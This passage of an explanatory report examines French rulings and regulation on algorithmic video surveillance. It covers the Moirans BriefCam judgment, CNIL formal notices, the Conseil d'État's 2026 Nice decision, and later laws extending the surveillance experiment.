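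Moirans had not defined a specific and explicit purpose for BriefCam. It had set no limits on the types of data, the area covered or the length of the processing, and had made no arrangements to inform the public.

The town relied on two documents. The first was the prefect's camera permit of April 2017, which originally covered 55 cameras at 27 sites. An amendment in October 2019 reduced the number of cameras to 50 and added new purposes. The court found that the permit did not authorise algorithmic processing. The second was a set of rules for the camera system that the town had adopted on 22 November 2018, before it put BriefCam into service. These rules contained nothing on the software.

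The court annulled the decision to use BriefCam and ordered the town to stop using it without delay. It refused the claimants' request for a penalty of 1,024 euros for each day the town failed to comply, saying only that there was no need for one. It awarded Le Querrec and the association 1,000 euros each for their costs, about a quarter of what they had sought. It awarded the town none of the 4,000 euros it had sought from each opponent.

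The court found one sufficient reason to annul the decision, so it declined to rule on the remaining arguments. It did not decide whether BriefCam processes biometric data, whether a town has the power to run such searches, or whether the missing impact assessment was enough to make the decision unlawful. The claimants or others can raise these points again.

### How far the court contradicted the CNIL

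La Quadrature du Net interpreted the ruling more broadly. In *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful*, a statement published the day after the judgment, it argued that the court "contradicts this position head-on", referring to the CNIL's view that a town may use BriefCam to answer judicial requests. According to the association, the court found the processing disproportionate and without a legal basis, even in criminal investigations.

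The orders give this reading some support. The court had the CNIL's observations and knew that the gendarmerie benefited from the software. It could have limited the annulment to searches that municipal officers ran on their own initiative. Instead it ordered Moirans to stop using BriefCam altogether, with no exception for judicial requests.

The reasoning supports it much less. The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble did not discuss the provisions on judicial requests or cross-checking software. It faulted Moirans for failing to define a purpose and adopt safeguards, and a decision with those defects is invalid as a whole, whatever the purpose of some of the searches. The CNIL also attaches conditions to searches on request, so one can accept its position and still think that Moirans deserved to lose. For any searches that municipal officers ran on their own initiative, the CNIL's rule leads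 to the same result as the judgment.

The court and the CNIL seem to disagree more clearly on one narrow point: which law applies to searches of recorded footage after a judicial request. According to the lawyer FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh, the CNIL had argued that the GDPR covers these searches. The court applied the Police-Justice Directive to all the uses it described, including those for the gendarmerie. If Ó Cobhthaigh reported the CNIL's argument correctly, the court rejected it, but that does not decide whether a town may carry out the searches.

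"Head-on" is therefore an overstatement. The judgment shows that a town cannot use BriefCam under its ordinary camera permit on the grounds that investigators sometimes need footage. It does not settle whether a town could lawfully use the software if it adopted detailed rules, limited the use to judicial requests, and told residents about it. The court examined whether the 2018 rules mentioned the software, which gives such a town some reason to think that better rules might help. The town would still face the arguments about its powers and about biometric data that the Grenoble judges did not reach.

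It would also have to deal with a later ruling about Nice. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État (2026) held that the law on street cameras does not authorise systematic automated analysis of their images, and that no other provision does. Read literally, this also covers recorded footage. However, the case concerned live alerts about cars parked outside schools, and the judges did not discuss the code of criminal procedure. The CNIL can therefore still argue that searches on judicial request are a separate matter.

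## Making the ruling count in other towns

The Grenoble judgment annulled a decision by one town, Moirans, and ordered it to stop using BriefCam. The order does not bind other towns that use the same program. Another administrative court could also reason differently, as the Lille judge did in the Roubaix case. Anyone who wants another town to stop using BriefCam has to persuade the town, get the CNIL to act against it, or sue.

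La Quadrature du Net began with persuasion. In its statement on the judgment, it named Saint-Denis, Reims and Brest as cities that had chosen this type of surveillance, and said people there could "now legitimately call for it to be stopped immediately". It is unclear how the three cities responded. The group did not specify which software each city used, but this may not matter much, since the Grenoble court's requirements apply to any software that systematically analyses street footage. A city with written rules for its software could still argue that it had avoided Moirans's mistakes.

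Writing to the mayor can help even if the mayor ignores the letter. In French administrative law, two months of silence generally counts as acceptance, but it counts as refusal when the request does not seek a decision about a particular person. A request to stop using surveillance software falls under this exception, so a resident could ask a court to annul the refusal. The resident would not need to find a revealed decision, but would still have to prove that the town uses the software.

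A ruling from the administrative court of appeal in Lyon, which hears appeals from Grenoble, would carry more weight with other courts. No appeal ruling is known.

### The CNIL's formal notices

The CNIL can act against many towns without a claimant in each. In December 2024, seven weeks before the Grenoble judgment, it published the results of its inspections at the interior ministry and in eight communes that used analysis software.

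The CNIL also found problems with the ministry's use of software other than BriefCam. The gendarmerie and the Paris police prefecture had been using Système V, the state's own program, since 2021 but had declared it only in autumn 2023. The prefecture had neither declared nor assessed two other programs, Axiom and Physical Analyzer. The CNIL also thought it likely that investigators had often failed to get a magistrate's authorisation for each case, because the ministry did not yet believe that the rules on cross-checking software applied. Any missing authorisations could matter to people whom investigators found with the software, but the CNIL's orders did not cover past cases.

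The CNIL only reminded the ministry of its legal obligations over the late declarations. The formal notice gave the ministry two months to send the missing declarations and impact assessments and to prevent officers from using facial recognition in any of these programs. The CNIL suggested that an administrator disable the function and that the system send an automatic alert if anyone switched it back on. If the ministry complied, the CNIL would close the case by letter. Otherwise, the CNIL's president could start sanction proceedings. It is unclear how the case ended.

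The CNIL also gave formal notice to six of the eight communes, without naming them. It found no use of facial recognition in any of the eight. Some used the software to spot illegal parking, wrong-way driving or gathering crowds, which the CNIL considers unlawful in principle. The CNIL accepted counting pedestrians, bicycles and lorries if the town told the public, but not every town had done so. It also accepted searches of recordings in response to judicial requests, on the conditions it had put forward in the Moirans case.

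Nice was probably one of the six. According to the Conseil d'État (2026), the CNIL inspected the city in April 2023 and gave it formal notice on 13 November 2024. The notice concerned two functions, which detect when something crosses a line or enters a zone. Nice had to produce an impact assessment for both and ask for the CNIL's opinion. As the court describes it, the notice did not require the city to switch them off. This was a mild response, given that the CNIL publicly called this kind of use unlawful in principle three weeks later.

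The CNIL mainly distinguished live analysis from analysis of recorded footage. Outside the Olympics experiment, it accepted live analysis of public space only for statistics. It treated searches of recordings for suspects differently because the code of criminal procedure already regulates them. Investigators must get a magistrate's authorisation, record the software's use in the case file and attach a report on the results.

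La Quadrature du Net accused the CNIL of rescuing the police and gendarmerie by accepting their "far-fetched legal interpretation". The accusation has some merit. The ministry's lawyers settled on that interpretation only in January 2023, after more than seven years of use, and once the CNIL had accepted it, the police could make their use of BriefCam lawful largely by sending in the missing documents. But the CNIL also found that the police had used the software unlawfully for years. Its insistence on the code's safeguards could also help defendants, because if investigators follow the rules, a defence lawyer will see from the file that the program was used and can contest it in a criminal court.

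The position is harder to defend for towns because the CNIL's public statement did not explain how a town's use of the software would get into the case file.

### The Conseil d'État's decision on Nice

The CNIL gave its opinion on Nice's two functions on 15 May 2025. It concluded that existing legislation did not permit the city's system for school entrances. The software scanned live images for vehicles parked illegally outside schools during opening hours and alerted the municipal police. In July the city asked the Conseil d'État to annul that part of the opinion. La Quadrature du Net was not a party to the case.

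Nice first challenged the CNIL's procedure, but failed because twelve of the CNIL's eighteen members had taken part in the vote, which was enough. The city mainly argued that the law on street cameras already allowed the system, since that law lets towns film to record traffic offences and to protect people in exposed places. It also argued that the software was not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act.

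The Conseil d'État dismissed the suit on 30 January 2026. It held that the law allows towns to install cameras but, because it does not mention algorithms, does not authorise systematic, automated analysis of the images. The judges found no other provision that did. The software's category under the AI Act made no difference, because French law still had to permit its use.

Nice's software detected cars and was meant to protect schoolchildren, which is about as sympathetic a use as a town could find. A town that wants alerts about people loitering in a square would find its use harder to defend.

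The Nice decision also goes further than the Grenoble judgment, which left other towns free to try to supply the purpose and safeguards that Moirans lacked. Under the Nice decision, a town cannot make live analysis lawful by adopting its own rules, however careful, because live analysis requires legislation.

Formally, the decision only leaves the CNIL's opinion in place and does not order Nice to switch anything off. It matters for other towns because lower administrative courts normally follow the Conseil d'État's interpretation of the law. A resident who sues over live alerts now has a much better precedent than the Moirans case.

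### Whether the decision covers recorded footage

Vincent Fauchoux, a lawyer writing for the firm DDG, reads the decision broadly. In his view, it effectively prevents local authorities from deploying VSA until Parliament adopts a specific legal framework.

The wording supports him. The court referred to the analysis of images "collected" in public spaces and did not limit this part of its reasoning to live images. The camera law also does not mention software for searching recordings. BriefCam detects everything that moves in a recording before an officer applies any filter, which fits the description "systematic and automated". *Nice*, a summary in English by the Conseil d'État, has an equally broad heading, which states that current legislation "does not permit algorithmic processing of CCTV images of public spaces".

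The summary's opening sentence is narrower, though, and concerns the processing "as implemented by the municipality of Nice". The judges described a system that worked continuously and in real time to prevent disorder. They did not discuss the code of criminal procedure, and the interior ministry, which relies on that code, was not a party.

If the court meant that no provision in any branch of law authorises automated analysis, it also outlawed the police's use of BriefCam and Système V, as well as the bicycle counts that the CNIL allows. The judges seem unlikely to have intended all this in a single sentence of a case about parking, so the CNIL's distinction between live and after-the-fact analysis probably survives for state investigators.

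Towns are more exposed legally, because a municipal officer who acts on their own initiative to search recordings for a fly-tipper cannot rely on the code of criminal procedure or, since the Nice decision, on the camera law. The court's reasoning should therefore apply to these searches too.

Whether a town can lawfully run searches in response to a judicial request is still open to argument. In the Moirans case, FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh argued that it cannot, because a town has no judicial police powers. The Nice decision gives his side another argument. If a camera law that does not mention analysis software does not authorise its use, a court may be reluctant to find that authority in the provisions on judicial requests, which oblige people to hand over information and do not mention the software either. The CNIL can answer that a request at least gives the town a legal reason to look for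 something, which Nice did not have when it scanned the street outside a school all day.

### Parliament's response

The Olympics experiment had already lapsed when the Conseil d'État ruled. According to La Quadrature du Net's *2025 Activity Report*, the government had tried to extend it to 2027 through a transport law, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it did not belong in that law. Parliament could fix this procedural defect by putting the extension in a more suitable bill, and the government chose one on the 2030 Winter Olympics.

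The Sénat adopted the final text of the Olympics bill on 5 February 2026, six days after the Nice decision. The text extends the experiment to 31 December 2027 and lets local camera-room staff who are not police officers receive the software's alerts, but only to pass them on to the municipal police. At least one municipal officer must supervise these staff at all times. Staff training must cover civil liberties and ethics, and a committee with an independent chair must evaluate the experiment by 30 September 2027. No Constitutional Council ruling on this law has been found.

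In July 2026, without waiting for the evaluation, Parliament adopted a broad public order law known as RIPOST. The Sénat (2026) had debated one of its articles in May under a title referring to the "extension and widening" of the VSA experiment. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August and struck down some parts, as RTL (2026) reported in *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"*.

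According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the experiment now runs until 2030. Besides events such as matches and concerts, the authorities can now use the software around buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. Each authorisation can last up to three months, and they can renew it for as long as the threat persists. A ministerial order will list the types of place. The association fears that surveillance could become almost permanent and reach any town in France. That depends on the list, but the fear would be well founded if it included stations or town halls.

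Under these laws, municipal police can receive alerts, but a mayor cannot start using the software without state authorisation. The experiment covers live detection of serious incidents, not the searches for fly-tippers that Moirans ran on recorded footage. It may not cover bad parking outside schools either, because that is not obviously a serious threat to safety.

A joint committee of both houses agreed provisions for RIPOST that divide number-plate work in a similar way (Assemblée nationale, 2026). The national police, gendarmerie and customs can sign agreements to receive data from plate readers installed by public authorities or private companies. Only these state services may use the data, and the text rules out facial recognition. A town can therefore help supply the data without gaining any new power to search it.

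Supporters of VSA think the partnership between town halls and police should go further. A Sénat bill to apply the Olympics rules more generally argues that town halls already pay for cameras that the police and gendarmerie use to protect everyone, and that algorithms would improve this arrangement. The software would look only for types of incident fixed in advance. An Assemblée nationale committee report on a separate bill for shops argues that legislation would let the technology advance within a secure legal framework.

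The best practical argument for the software is probably the shortage of people to watch the screens. Toulouse, for example, has 710 cameras and 43 operators, so each operator would have more than 16 cameras even if all the operators worked at once. Operators could use help, but the shortage doesn't show that the software provides it. According to La Quadrature du Net, the committee that evaluated the first phase of the experiment criticised the technology's effectiveness and usefulness.

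Opponents can still challenge individual authorisations, but late publication has made this difficult. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale relays the findings of the Defender of Rights, an independent official who monitors respect for civil liberties. The Paris police prefecture signed an order for the 2024 Games on 25 July, for use from the next day, but published it only on 30 July, so nobody could contest it before the software went into use. Other orders appeared the day before use began, too late for an urgent application to help. The longer authorisations under RIPOST may make challenges easier, since a judge could still suspend a three-month order a week after it began.

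### Towns and local groups after the ruling

The Moirans judgment did little to restrain the large city of Toulouse. Jusquiame (2026), in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique*, reported that the municipal police there had tested VSA software from the French company Orasio until 1 February 2026. The article gives the start date as 22 March, apparently in 2025, which would be two months after the Grenoble court ruled. The test ended two days after the Nice decision, though this may be a coincidence.

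It is unclear whether the city analysed live video, searched recordings or did both, so it is hard to say which ruling the test would have breached. Jusquiame quotes Florian Fournier, Orasio's co-founder, from a television programme in May 2025. He said the company was technically ready to use a photograph to find a person passing a street camera, if the law one day allowed it in extreme cases. His statement is not evidence that Toulouse used facial recognition.

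La Quadrature du Net cannot sue every town that tries such software. The Moirans case alone took almost three and a half years. The group's activity report lists 10 or 11 staff and a loss of nearly 50,000 euros for 2025. The group had lost the support of the Open Society Foundation, a long-standing funder, and says it lacked the resources to campaign against two surveillance bills at once. Its account of the year's work on surveillance presents Moirans as a victory but mentions no suit against a second town. It is unclear whether the group has brought one since.

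The association is instead trying to make local groups more independent. In 2025 it supported established Technopolice groups in Marseille, Montpellier, and Paris and its suburbs. It also supported new ones in places including Grenoble, Lyon, Bordeaux and Brest, one of the cities it had mentioned after the judgment. It wants the groups to form a network that can run without it. Such groups are well placed to do what Le Querrec did in Moirans.

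They may also have to check that towns obey existing rulings. La Quadrature du Net reports that shops are still installing software that analyses customers' movements on a large scale, although it says both the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have declared this unlawful. A short municipal test is even harder to catch. The one in Toulouse had been over for more than eight months when Jusquiame's article on the city appeared on 19 October 2026, so it was too late for a judge hearing an urgent application to stop it.
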